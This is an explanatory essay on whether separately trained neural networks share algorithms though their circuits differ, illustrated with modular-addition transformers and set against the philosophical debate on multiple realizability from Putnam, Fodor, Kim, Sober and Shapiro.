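# Universality of Algorithms Across Neural Networks and the Case for Explaining Them at the Level of Algorithms

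## The argument and the terms it uses

Universality is the hypothesis that neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features, circuits or algorithms. It comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It also bears on an older philosophical question about how much detail an explanation of a complex system should contain. Separately trained networks sometimes appear to solve a task with the same algorithm but carry it out with different parts. One argument based on this pattern is that networks should be explained at the level of algorithms, because the algorithm is what they have in common.

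Modular addition is a small, well-studied case. To add two numbers modulo 113, one adds them and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained five small networks on 30 per cent of all such sums. The runs differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Two of the networks, for example, each had an average loss (a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers) of about 0.0000002 on the 8,900 or so sums held back from training. A single wrong answer would have made that average hundreds of times larger, so both networks got every one of those sums right.

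The two networks look different inside. Both place the numbers 0 to 112 around circles and add by adding angles, but they wind the numbers round at different rates, or frequencies. One network uses frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, so counting from 0 to 112 goes twice round one circle, nine times round the next, and so on. The other uses 40, 44 and 53. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these frequencies from a network's output scores, it did worse than guessing, and when they deleted everything else, it did slightly better than before. They did not compare the two networks' weights directly, but weights built on different frequencies cannot be the same.

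One could try to explain the success that the two networks share by listing their weights, a little over 200,000 in each, but this would give two enormous explanations with little in common. A shorter explanation, which covers both networks, is that they add angles.

### Weights, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output through many steps of arithmetic. Each *neuron* multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. The addition networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Transformers also contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the input to another. In *Understanding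 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which attention heads route and combine information across positions and blocks of ordinary neurons transform it. The addition networks read an input of the form "a b =" and give their answer at the equals sign, so information about both numbers must first reach that position.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the loss on the training examples. Two runs that differ only in seed therefore differ only by chance. But in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of tiny networks that add modulo 10, the seed could decide whether a network learned the general rule or only memorised its training sums. So "shared success" refers only to the runs that succeeded, and explaining how those networks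 add does not by itself explain why training produced them.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so single neurons are often a poor unit for describing what a network has learned. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It proposes *features* as the basic unit instead, where a feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. Definitions still vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) requires that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors, whereas Barez and colleagues require that its activation both predict some concept and causally affect it.

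The word "feature" is also ambiguous, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. It sometimes means something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes the property of the input that this represents. Two networks could both represent curves, and so share a feature in the second sense, even if the neurons involved had nothing in common. A claim that networks learn "the same features" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

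A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In the image network that Olah and colleagues studied, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The window, wheel and car features, with the weights that join them, make up a circuit.

An *algorithm* is a sequence of steps over intermediate variables that turns inputs into outputs, stated without naming the components that carry it out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may write it with a linked list and another with a queue, but both programs follow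 the same strategy even though their machine code differs. The intermediate variables are called *algorithmic variables*. In the addition networks, one such variable is the angle that represents a + b.

How much detail to leave out when describing an algorithm is partly a choice. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the sines and cosines in the addition networks as implementation details and describes the algorithm, conceptually, as composing rotations. Someone else could reasonably include the trigonometry in the algorithm.

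### Levels of description and kinds of universality

The usual way to sort these descriptions comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis for systems that process information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level describes the function the register computes, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and what steps it takes, for instance that it uses decimal digits, starts from the rightmost column and carries. The implementation level describes the physical parts that perform these steps, such as gears or silicon.

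Marr put representation and procedure on the same level, so a register that works in decimal and one that works in binary differ at the algorithmic level, even though both add column by column and carry. Marr's scheme alone does not determine whether the two addition networks also differ at that level, or only in implementation, because one uses frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and the other uses 40, 44 and 53.

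*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the levels to comparing networks and separates representation from procedure, which gives four kinds of universality. The last column below applies them to the two addition networks.

| Kind of universality | What the networks have in common | Example | The two addition networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Outputs for given inputs | Two language models predict the same next word | Same answer to every sum |
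| Algorithmic | Computational steps | Every network trained to sort uses one sorting method | Both add angles |
| Representational | Information in the activations | Every network encodes position in the text | Both encode the numbers as angles, but lay them out differently |
| Implementation | Jobs of individual components | Each network has a neuron for French text | A neuron tuned to frequency 2 in one has no counterpart in the other |

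All four are usually matters of degree. Gurnee and colleagues allow universality to range from exact structural identity to a loose family resemblance. They also define it relative to a particular change, such as a different seed, network size, training data or training method. They treat a change of seed as the smallest of these, so similarity across seeds gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect across larger changes. Even across seeds, only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons in their language models had close counterparts in the other models.

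The argument about explanation relies more on a coarser distinction. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality from weak. *Strong universality* holds that the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. *Weak universality* holds that common principles recur, but the features and circuits that implement them are somewhat arbitrary in any given network. Barez and colleagues define weak universality differently, as convergence on algorithms or recurring computational patterns, which is a stronger claim than common principles if "algorithm" is taken strictly. This report uses the term for both definitions, but it will matter which one an experiment supports.

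### What the hypothesis was first for

The idea of universality predates the terms now used for it. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent, but they could have reached that accuracy by learning different things. To check, the researchers paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it best. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, while others matched poorly, with correlations in the first layer falling to about 0.3. The researchers concluded that networks learn a common core of features along with rarer ones that only some of them learn.

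Five years later Olah and colleagues made three "speculative claims" about neural networks. One was universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors in four families of vision networks but called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that correlation, the measure Li's group relied on, can mislead, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would fire on many of the same pictures.

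They wanted findings about one network to apply to others, because working out a circuit takes so much labour that it is worthwhile only if the result holds for more than one network. If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and refer to it when studying networks. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few networks of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Universality mattered to Chughtai and colleagues for the same reason, since much of the field studies toy networks in the hope that the findings will carry over to large ones.

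Using universality to choose a level of explanation requires different facts from using it to support the hope that findings will transfer between networks. Transfer would work best if everything recurred, including circuits, but the argument about levels requires circuits to vary. Under strong universality, one circuit diagram would serve for all networks, so an appeal to what they share could not favour the algorithm over the circuit. The argument therefore requires weak universality to be true and strong universality to be false, which is plausible on current evidence. Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in their own networks, and Barez and colleagues judge weak universality to be the better supported of the two.

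### The argument in four steps

The argument also needs the idea of *proportionality*, which comes from the philosophy of causation and requires that a cause be described with neither more nor less detail than makes a difference to the effect. On the interventionist view, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, something is a cause if changing it while holding other things steady changes the effect. Suppose burning toast sets off a smoke alarm. "A slice of rye bread burned" names something that made a difference, but it is too specific, because white bread would have done the same. "Someone was making breakfast" is too general, because most breakfasts don't set off the alarm. "Smoke reached the sensor" has about the right amount of detail.

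The argument also uses the term *realization* for the relation between a higher-level state or process and the lower-level one that constitutes it in a given system. A network's circuit realizes its algorithm much as the gears in an old cash register realize the carrying of digits. The argument runs as follows, with the main threat to each step beside it.

1. The networks' circuits differ in relevant ways. This fails if the differences are mere relabelling: as Li and colleagues note, shuffling the neurons in a layer and moving their connections along with them gives new tables of weights and an equivalent network.
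2. The networks' algorithm is the same. This fails if the sameness appears only under a description so loose that almost any network able to do the task would fit it.
3. What many realizers share is what explains their common behaviour. This fails if each network's circuit already explains that network's behaviour in full, so that the shared description merely summarises the separate explanations.
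4. So algorithmic variables are the proportionate level of explanation. This fails if details of the circuit still make a difference to the output once the algorithmic variables are fixed.

The claim about realizers comes from Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who argued that a kind with many physical realizations is best explained at the higher level. The claims about circuits and algorithms are empirical, but experiments alone cannot establish them, because both depend on how finely one describes a network. A description coarse enough to give the two addition networks the same algorithm may also make their circuits look alike, while one fine enough to show clearly that the circuits differ may show that the algorithms differ too. The argument therefore needs a principled level of detail at which both claims hold.

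The argument also needs to specify which effect it is explaining. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one correct decomposition and hold that the useful level depends on what the inquirer wants to understand, predict or control. The two addition networks partly support this view. "They add angles" is a promising explanation of why both networks get every sum right. But nothing the two networks have in common can explain why deleting frequencies 40, 44 and 53 ruins one and should leave the other unharmed.

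## Putnam and Fodor on explanation with many realizers

A kind is *multiply realizable* if relevantly different lower-level kinds can realize it. For example, coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer can all serve as money. From the 1960s on, philosophers drew two conclusions from multiple realizability. The first is that the higher-level kind is not identical with any lower-level kind, and the science that studies it does not reduce to a lower-level science. The second is that the higher-level account explains what happens better than the lower-level one does.

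Irreducibility does not imply the claim about explanation, though people often conflate the two. Even if money is distinct from every metal and every kind of paper, a description of the metal and paper might still explain a particular purchase well.

Irreducibility is easy to establish for neural networks, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The two addition networks add angles at different frequencies, so adding angles cannot be the same thing as using either set of frequencies. But irreducibility does not help a researcher choose between explaining the networks by their angles and explaining them by their circuits, so the argument for the level of algorithms needs the claim about explanation.

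### Pain and the octopus

Putnam originally argued against the view, defended by J. J. C. Smart and others, that every psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain, much as water is H₂O. In *The nature of mental states* (1967, reprinted in 1975), he accepted such identities in principle, pointing out that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy even though people knew that stoves were hot long before they knew about molecules. But he thought the brain-state theory was probably false as a matter of fact.

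To defend the claim that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, one has to find a state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in this state when they feel pain. So would any extraterrestrial that can feel pain, because the identity has to hold as a matter of natural law.

Putnam allowed that there might be such a state. The eyes of octopuses and mammals developed from different kinds of cells and ended up with nearly the same structure, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same physical basis for pain. But the theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, occurs in both an octopus and a mammal with different underlying brain states. Putnam found it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. He noticed that a brain-state theorist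 could call "the octopus state or the mammal state" a single physical state, but dismissed this as too ad hoc to take seriously. Much of the later debate is about whether that dismissal was justified.

Putnam's own hypothesis was that pain is a *functional state*. Such a state is defined by a table that lists, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of the creature's movements. The table specifies internal states only by their place in this pattern, not by what they consist of. Putnam remarked that everything fits some table of this kind, and he later developed this into an argument that such descriptions are too easy to satisfy. He preferred functional states partly because people identify hunger and thirst by behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it never tried to drink, for example. Similar behaviour is some reason to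 suspect a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises: some mental kinds have distinct physical realizers, and a kind with distinct physical realizers cannot be identical to any one of them. These premises imply that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind, but they do not establish whether the mental or the physical description explains more.

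Putnam's remark about behaviour also applies to networks, but it gives only modest support. If two networks agree on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, that is a reason to suspect that they use the same algorithm, but a stored table of answers would agree with them too.

### The peg and the board

Putnam took up explanation directly in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). His main example, as Sober retells it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), is a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch on each side. Putnam asks why a cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

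The obvious explanation for why a square peg won't go through a round hole is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg is too wide, corner to corner, for the hole. One could also list the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board and, with enough computing power, deduce that the peg never gets through. Putnam said that this deduction is either not an explanation or a "terrible" one, and he did not much mind which. It includes the relevant fact along with an enormous amount of irrelevant detail.

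Putnam thought the explanation from shape and rigidity was better because it is more general, not because people lack the patience to follow the one from atomic positions. He quoted with approval Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation survives small changes in its assumptions. The explanation from shape and rigidity still works if the peg is steel, or if its atoms sit slightly differently, whereas the list of positions fits only one peg at one moment. Scientists look for laws, and the explanation from shape brings out the relevant ones.

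The argument about networks depends on this claim. The 200,000 or so weights of an addition network are like the particle positions. A little more training would change them all slightly, and retraining from a new seed would change them completely, but "the network adds angles" could remain true in both cases.

But Putnam compared the highest level of description with the lowest, and a circuit lies in between. A description of an addition network's circuit would include its frequencies and the neurons tuned to them, but would leave out most of what the list of weights contains. His peg example is therefore a good reason to think that a list of weights is too detailed, but much less of a reason to think that a circuit is.

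### Laws, bridge laws and money

In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. He called these the special sciences and argued against the view that they all reduce to physics.

Ruth Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, illustrates simple reduction with a rule that cooks know: baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then use chemistry to explain why the rule holds. Fodor's general scheme has the same parts. S₁ and S₂ are kinds in the special science, P₁ and P₂ are kinds in the lower-level science, and a single arrow means roughly "brings about".

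| Formula | Role | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ → S₂ | Law of the special science | Baking soda with something sour makes bubbles |
| S₁ ↔ P₁ | Bridge law | Soda with something sour is sodium bicarbonate with hydrogen ions |
| S₂ ↔ P₂ | Bridge law | The bubbling is the release of carbon dioxide |
| P₁ → P₂ | Law of the lower-level science | Bicarbonate with hydrogen ions releases carbon dioxide |

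On this account, a special science reduces to physics if all its laws can be reduced by the scheme. The bridge laws must be real laws, and each must connect a natural kind of the special science with a natural kind of physics. Fodor uses "natural kind" to mean, roughly, the sort of thing that a science's laws are about. Many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law applies to them for that reason, so they do not form a natural kind. Fodor admits that he explains kinds in terms of laws and laws in terms of kinds, and that he doesn't know how to avoid this circularity.

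Fodor's main example is Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people hoard the more valuable kind, and it disappears from circulation. In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) discusses the example of Germany in the 1920s, where people hoarded gold after quantities of paper money entered the economy.

Suppose Gresham's law is true. To reduce it, one needs a bridge law that says what a monetary exchange is in physical terms. Fodor accepts that every such exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. The best that physics could offer is a disjunction, a list joined by "or":

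S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Laws also have to cover cases that could happen but don't, so the list would have to include every physically possible system of money, with no obvious end. Fodor says it would be an accident on a cosmic scale if that list matched a natural kind of physics.

Fodor argues that the whole disjunction does not count as a kind just because each item on it does, since joining laws with "or" does not produce a law. He counts it as a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and as another that friction causes heat. It is also true that sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but he doubts that anyone would call that a law. If the disjunction of monetary exchanges is not a kind, the bridge statement is true but not a law, and the reduction fails. This argument leaves *token physicalism* intact, the claim that each particular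 event is a physical event, whether or not its kind corresponds to a physical kind.

So far this is an argument for irreducibility. Fodor comes closer to explanation when he imagines economists who classify money by its physics, with a separate kind for each physical realization. They could state a law about monetary system 1, another about monetary system 2, and so on, but they could no longer generalize about monetary systems.

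Fodor still saw a role for lower-level explanation. He thought the purpose of reduction is to show the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the special sciences' laws. Physics also accounts for exceptions to those laws. Gresham's law, for example, may fail on some occasion because that exchange had a physical feature that economists have no reason to track. Putnam judged the particle-level explanation much more harshly.

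Fodor's scheme fits the addition networks up to a point. S₁ could be that a network holds the angle for a + b, and S₂ that it gives the right answer. P₁ would then be a pattern of activations at one network's frequencies, P₂ a pattern at the other's, and the list would go on through other seeds. But unlike wampum, bills and cheques, the items on this list have a common form. In each network the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113 on each circle, and only the frequency k varies. Since k and 113 − k give the same circle in opposite directions, k can be any whole number from 1 to 56. There are nearly 400,000 ways to choose three or four such frequencies, and one short formula covers them all, so this disjunction is not wild in the way Fodor's case against disjunctive kinds requires.

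### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that mental states have many realizers but argued that this is a problem for Fodor, because psychology has no unified subject matter if the realizers are as different as Fodor needs them to be.

Kim uses jade as an analogy. What people call jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of green samples seem to confirm that jade is green, and then every one of them turns out to be jadeite. The samples would still support the claim that jadeite is green, but they would be no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not *projectible*, which means that observed cases do not support it for unobserved ones as they would if it were a law. Kim concludes that it is just two laws joined together, one for each mineral.

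Any kind can be split like this, and Kim accepts that this alone doesn't rule out laws about it. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but "emeralds are green" is still a law because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. A disjunction is a problem only when its members are so unlike that evidence about one has no bearing on the others.

Kim then applies this to pain. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim says they should not expect the same of Martians, whose nervous systems work quite differently, since the generalization holds for people because of how human brains work. He also asks why pain isn't too heterogeneous to be a kind, if the list of physical states it goes with as a matter of law is. A functionalist may say that pain is the property of having some state that plays the pain role. Kim replies that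 this is the same property as having one of the states on the list, and that a shorter name for the list does not make its members more alike.

This leaves Fodor with a dilemma. If the realizers are really unlike, evidence about one does not carry over to another, and the higher-level generalization has to be replaced by a separate one for each realizer. If evidence does carry over, the realizers presumably have something in common that explains why, and the lower-level disjunction is not so disorderly after all. Kim thinks psychology faces the first outcome, with a theory of human pain, a theory of reptilian pain and so on, each reducible to the physiology of the creatures it covers. These *local reductions* have respectable precedents, including temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a plasma,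 and textbooks still present it as a successful reduction.

The other side of the dilemma applies to two networks that differ only in seed, since they are more like two people than like a person and a Martian. If a third network also placed its numbers at angles 2πka/113 and added those angles, we could reasonably expect it to get the sums right too, even if nobody had seen its frequencies before. "Networks that add angles get the sums right" thus looks projectible, unlike "jade is green". But this expectation rests on a geometrical pattern in the activations, so the networks also have something in common below the level of the algorithm.

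### Fodor's reply to Kim

Fodor answered in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997). He argued that pain is not related to its realizers in the way jade is related to its two minerals. Being jade is just being jadeite or nephrite, so nothing else could be jade. But if functionalists are right, pain could have realizers that no actual creature has, so being in pain is not the same as having one of the actual realizers.

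Fodor also had an answer to how pain could be a kind when the list of its realizers is not. As Sober reports it, Fodor allowed a disjunction in a bridge law only if it is "independently certified", meaning that it also appears in laws at its own level. Pain may appear in the laws of psychology. Fodor would say that the disjunction of all its physical realizers appears in no law of physics, and is in the bridge law only to give pain a physical counterpart.

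More broadly, Fodor thought that whether there are laws about pain is for the world to settle, and that philosophers cannot rule them out in advance. Since the special sciences do find reliable regularities, he took it that very different mechanisms somehow converge on the same large-scale behaviour. He freely admitted that he didn't know why they should. (The philosopher Robert Batterman later looked to physics for an answer.)

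This admission bothers Loewer because, if the laws of physics already determine what every particle in an economy will do, it is hard to see how Gresham's law could be a further law governing those particles. He contrasts this picture with a more modest one, in which the special sciences use their own vocabulary to describe patterns that the laws of physics already produce. The special sciences are then independent of physics in their concepts and evidence, but they don't add any laws to those of physics.

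The modest picture is enough for neural networks, since no one thinks that a law of angle addition operates alongside the arithmetic of the weights. But Fodor's test for disjunctions is awkward for the argument about networks. Suppose that, across seeds, an addition network fails when someone deletes whatever frequencies it uses. That would be a generalization about the networks' internal parts that refers to the whole family of frequency patterns, so the disjunction of those patterns would have independent certification. Fodor's reply may therefore show that pain, unlike jade, is a single kind, without showing that networks with different frequencies have no lower-level kind in common.

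### Generality and depth

Kim challenged the higher-level kinds. Sober accepts them and grants that explanations in terms of them are usually more general, but he denies that this makes them better. A particle-by-particle account of the peg is less general but deeper, and science has a use for both. He says the choice between them in a given case is a matter of taste.

He allows that some proposed explanations fail. It would be wrong, for example, to say that the peg passes through the square hole because it is green, since its colour is irrelevant. The particles, however, do bring about the result. Describing them all may tell listeners more than they want to know, but that is different from failing to explain the result.

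Sober also doesn't think that unity settles which account of the peg to cite. Scientists often have good reason to believe a unified theory over a disunified one, because it is likely to predict better. But that is a reason for accepting a theory, and here both accounts are true.

He makes the value of detail vivid with cigarettes. Imagine that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, depending on the brand. Smoking then has two realizers, and Putnam's standard implies that it is unhelpful to say which of them a patient inhaled. Yet the probability of cancer given smoking is only an average over the two:

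Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

If carcinogen A₁ gives a 30 per cent risk of cancer and carcinogen A₂ a 10 per cent risk, and half of smokers inhale A₁ while the other half inhale A₂, the average risk for smokers is 20 per cent, which is wrong for every individual smoker. The two carcinogens might also cause different tumours that need different treatment. Sober adds that cancer research is better off because oncologists have not accepted the multiple realizability argument.

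Sober makes a similar complaint about Fodor's argument. The higher-level law follows from the separate lower-level laws and the disjunctive bridge statements, and Sober sees no reason why the word "or" should stop this derivation from being an explanation. The law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure covers 101°C, 102°C and so on, and nobody objects to it.

Lower-level descriptions also have a kind of completeness that higher-level ones lack. If the physical facts at a given time determine all the higher-level facts at that time, then once you know all the physical facts, learning the higher-level ones cannot change the probability of anything that happens later. But learning the physical facts can change those probabilities even when you already know the higher-level ones, as the two carcinogens show. In an addition network, for example, the weights and the input fix the output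 exactly, so someone who could do all the arithmetic would learn nothing more about the output from being told that the network adds angles.

One reply is that lower-level explanations miss some patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1, because the pedestrian knows the emergency number and wants to call for help. A physiological account would trace one way of learning the number, one way of noticing a crash and one series of muscle movements, but it would miss the generalization that covers everyone else who does the same. This is a good point about description, but Sober can accept it, because physiology could still explain each call without having a word for the pattern.

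A better reply appeals to relevance rather than generality. Putnam hinted at this reply in a footnote that Sober quotes and then sets aside. Even if only ordinary protoplasm could realize human psychology, Putnam wrote, identifying psychological states with their physical realizations would have no explanatory value in psychology. The psychological and physical descriptions would then apply to exactly the same creatures, so the advantage of the psychological one could not be that it covers more cases.

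The peg shows what the advantage might be. If we rearrange its particles but keep its size, shape and rigidity the same, it will still go through the square hole and get stuck at the round one. If we shave off its corners, it will go through both. The result depends on the particles only through the peg's size, shape and rigidity, and this is a fact about the peg, just as it is a fact about the peg that its colour doesn't matter. Sober objects to a related argument on the grounds that we can't change the peg's dimensions while keeping all its particles where they are, so no test could show that the dimensions cause the result and the particles don't. But the reply concerns only which fact about the particles makes the difference, so it is compatible with the particles having effects too.

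This seems right, so choosing a level is not always a matter of taste. But it also makes the claim about explanation weaker than Putnam and many of his followers wanted. The higher-level account is better only where the remaining details make no difference to the effect in question, and having many realizers does not guarantee that. For example, both carcinogens realize smoking, but it matters a great deal which one a smoker inhales.

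Whether an explanation of the two addition networks needs to mention their frequencies depends on the effect being explained. Replacing one set of frequencies with the other doesn't change whether the answers are correct, so an explanation of why the networks succeed can leave the frequencies out. But a network that adds angles scores each possible answer by how closely its position on the circles matches that of the sum, so the gap between the scores of the right answer and the runner-up depends on the frequencies. Explaining how much noise it would take to make one of these networks give a wrong answer therefore requires knowing which frequencies it uses.

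## Which differences between circuits count as different realizations

Two networks trained from different seeds differ in nearly every weight, but that alone doesn't make them different realizations of one algorithm. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro made the general point in 2000 with corkscrews. A red waiter's corkscrew and a blue one pull corks in the same way, because colour doesn't affect how they work. Less obviously, the same is true of a steel one and an aluminium one. The metals differ in many respects, but Shapiro writes that in the properties that matter for removing corks, "they are identical" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

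*The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* notes that Shapiro did accept a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one as a real case of multiple realization, because they apply force to the cork by different mechanical means. The waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that braces against the rim of the bottle, while the winged one has two arms that the user pushes down.

Shapiro also thought that few laws are true of all the different realizations of a function. If two things share most of the properties that matter to their function, they are not different realizations of it. If they share few, the few laws true of both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. For networks, a dull law would be that every network that has learned to add gives the right sums. Kim raised a similar dilemma about unlike realizers.

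### A test with four conditions

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, turned this idea into a test. A and B are multiple realizations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One scientific classification puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
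4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Corkscrews with differently coloured handles fail the third condition, which requires the difference to be relevant. Corkscrews with slightly different handle lengths satisfy it, since length matters to how a corkscrew works, but they fail the fourth, because small differences in length are ordinary variation within one kind of corkscrew. Polger and Shapiro give a biological example in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, where they say that a crow's wing with more feathers than another crow's is not a different way of being a wing.

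The test is strict because philosophers meant multiple realization to be an obstacle to identifying mental states with brain states, and trivial differences, such as those in feather count, don't create one. The argument about networks likewise requires circuits to differ enough that an explanation of one can't be carried over to the other just by changing a few labels.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Couch worries about the test because scientists in one field often disagree about how to classify things. This is a serious problem for neural networks because there is no settled classification of circuits. Mazviita Chirimuuta worries that the test would exclude many biological systems that keep working despite changes in their parts, and so miss something interesting about how living things are organized. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts the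 test but argues that living things pass it more often than Polger and Shapiro suppose. It adds that a set of parts and their organization together realize a function, so a difference in either could count as a different realization.

Rosenberg (2001), replying to Shapiro in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, gives a general reason to expect differences that matter. He argues that natural selection acts on structures through their effects, so it does not favour one structure over another when their effects are the same. Over time, causally different structures will therefore evolve to do the same job. Most genes are DNA, for example, but retroviruses use RNA, and prions pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Training resembles selection because it adjusts weights mainly by their effect on the loss. But Rosenberg's argument also relies on billions of years of competition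 in changing environments, and two training runs with the same architecture and data have far less room to diverge.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had raised a different doubt in 1999. They argued that multiple realization looks common because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers will say that an octopus and a person share a psychological state if their behaviour is loosely similar, but that their brain states differ if there is a small anatomical difference. Describing both at the same level of detail, they argued, removes the apparent mismatch. They pointed out that neuroscientists routinely study the brains of other species to learn how human vision works, which would make little sense if the mechanisms had nothing in common.

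Shapiro himself later found a weakness in this evidence. The comparisons used homologous brain structures, which one would expect to be alike because they descend from a common ancestor. Comparing brains that differ but support similar vision would be a better test. Most comparisons of networks across seeds have the same weakness, because the networks share an architecture and differ only by chance.

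The objection about mismatched grain still applies to anyone who compares a coarse description such as "adds angles" with a list of weights. Polger and Shapiro's conditions help because they specify which fine differences to ignore.

### From reordered neurons to different operations

The smallest difference is in the order of the neurons. Take a network with two neurons that outputs the smaller of two non-negative numbers, *a* and *b*. One neuron computes max(0, *a*), the other computes max(0, *a* − *b*), and the output is the first minus the second. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the neurons give 5 and 2, and the output is 3. Now swap the neurons, moving their connections along with them:

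| | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into neuron 1 (from *a*, from *b*) | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Weights into neuron 2 (from *a*, from *b*) | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Weights from neurons 1 and 2 to the output | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Neurons' values when *a* = 5, *b* = 3 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |

Four of the six weights have changed, but the network does the same arithmetic in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten doesn't change the output either. Like the colour of a corkscrew, these changes fail the test, because they don't affect how the network finds the smaller number.

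Rotation is a less obvious change of the same sort. In a transformer, attention heads and blocks of neurons communicate through the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that each component reads from and adds to. If one component writes the pair (3, 4) and another reads it with weights (2, 1), the result is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both pairs by 90 degrees turns them into (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is still 10. If one rotates everything written to the stream and all the weights that read from it in the same way, the individual numbers change but the computation doesn't. (One first has to absorb the scaling factors of the network's normalization steps into neighbouring weights.) This does not work for the neurons inside a block, because each neuron replaces its own negative values with zero, and a rotation would mix the neurons' values before that step.

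In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that much of the difference between separately trained transformers is of this kind. He trained *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into features, on one network and applied them to another trained from a different seed. The autoencoders reconstructed the second network's activations less accurately than always guessing the average would have. After he fitted a single rotation between the two networks' activations, the same autoencoders worked almost as well as on the first network. This held for tiny transformers that check brackets and for nine versions of Pythia-70m, the smallest model used here from Pythia, a family of open language models.

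But the networks were not rotated copies of each other. When McCann used one bracket network to predict how much each component would matter in another, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.52 to 0.69, below the 0.99 he had set as a pass mark. Rotating the stream doesn't change the effect of removing a component, so rotation can't explain this mismatch. Unless the alignment paired the wrong components, these networks divide the computation differently among their components.

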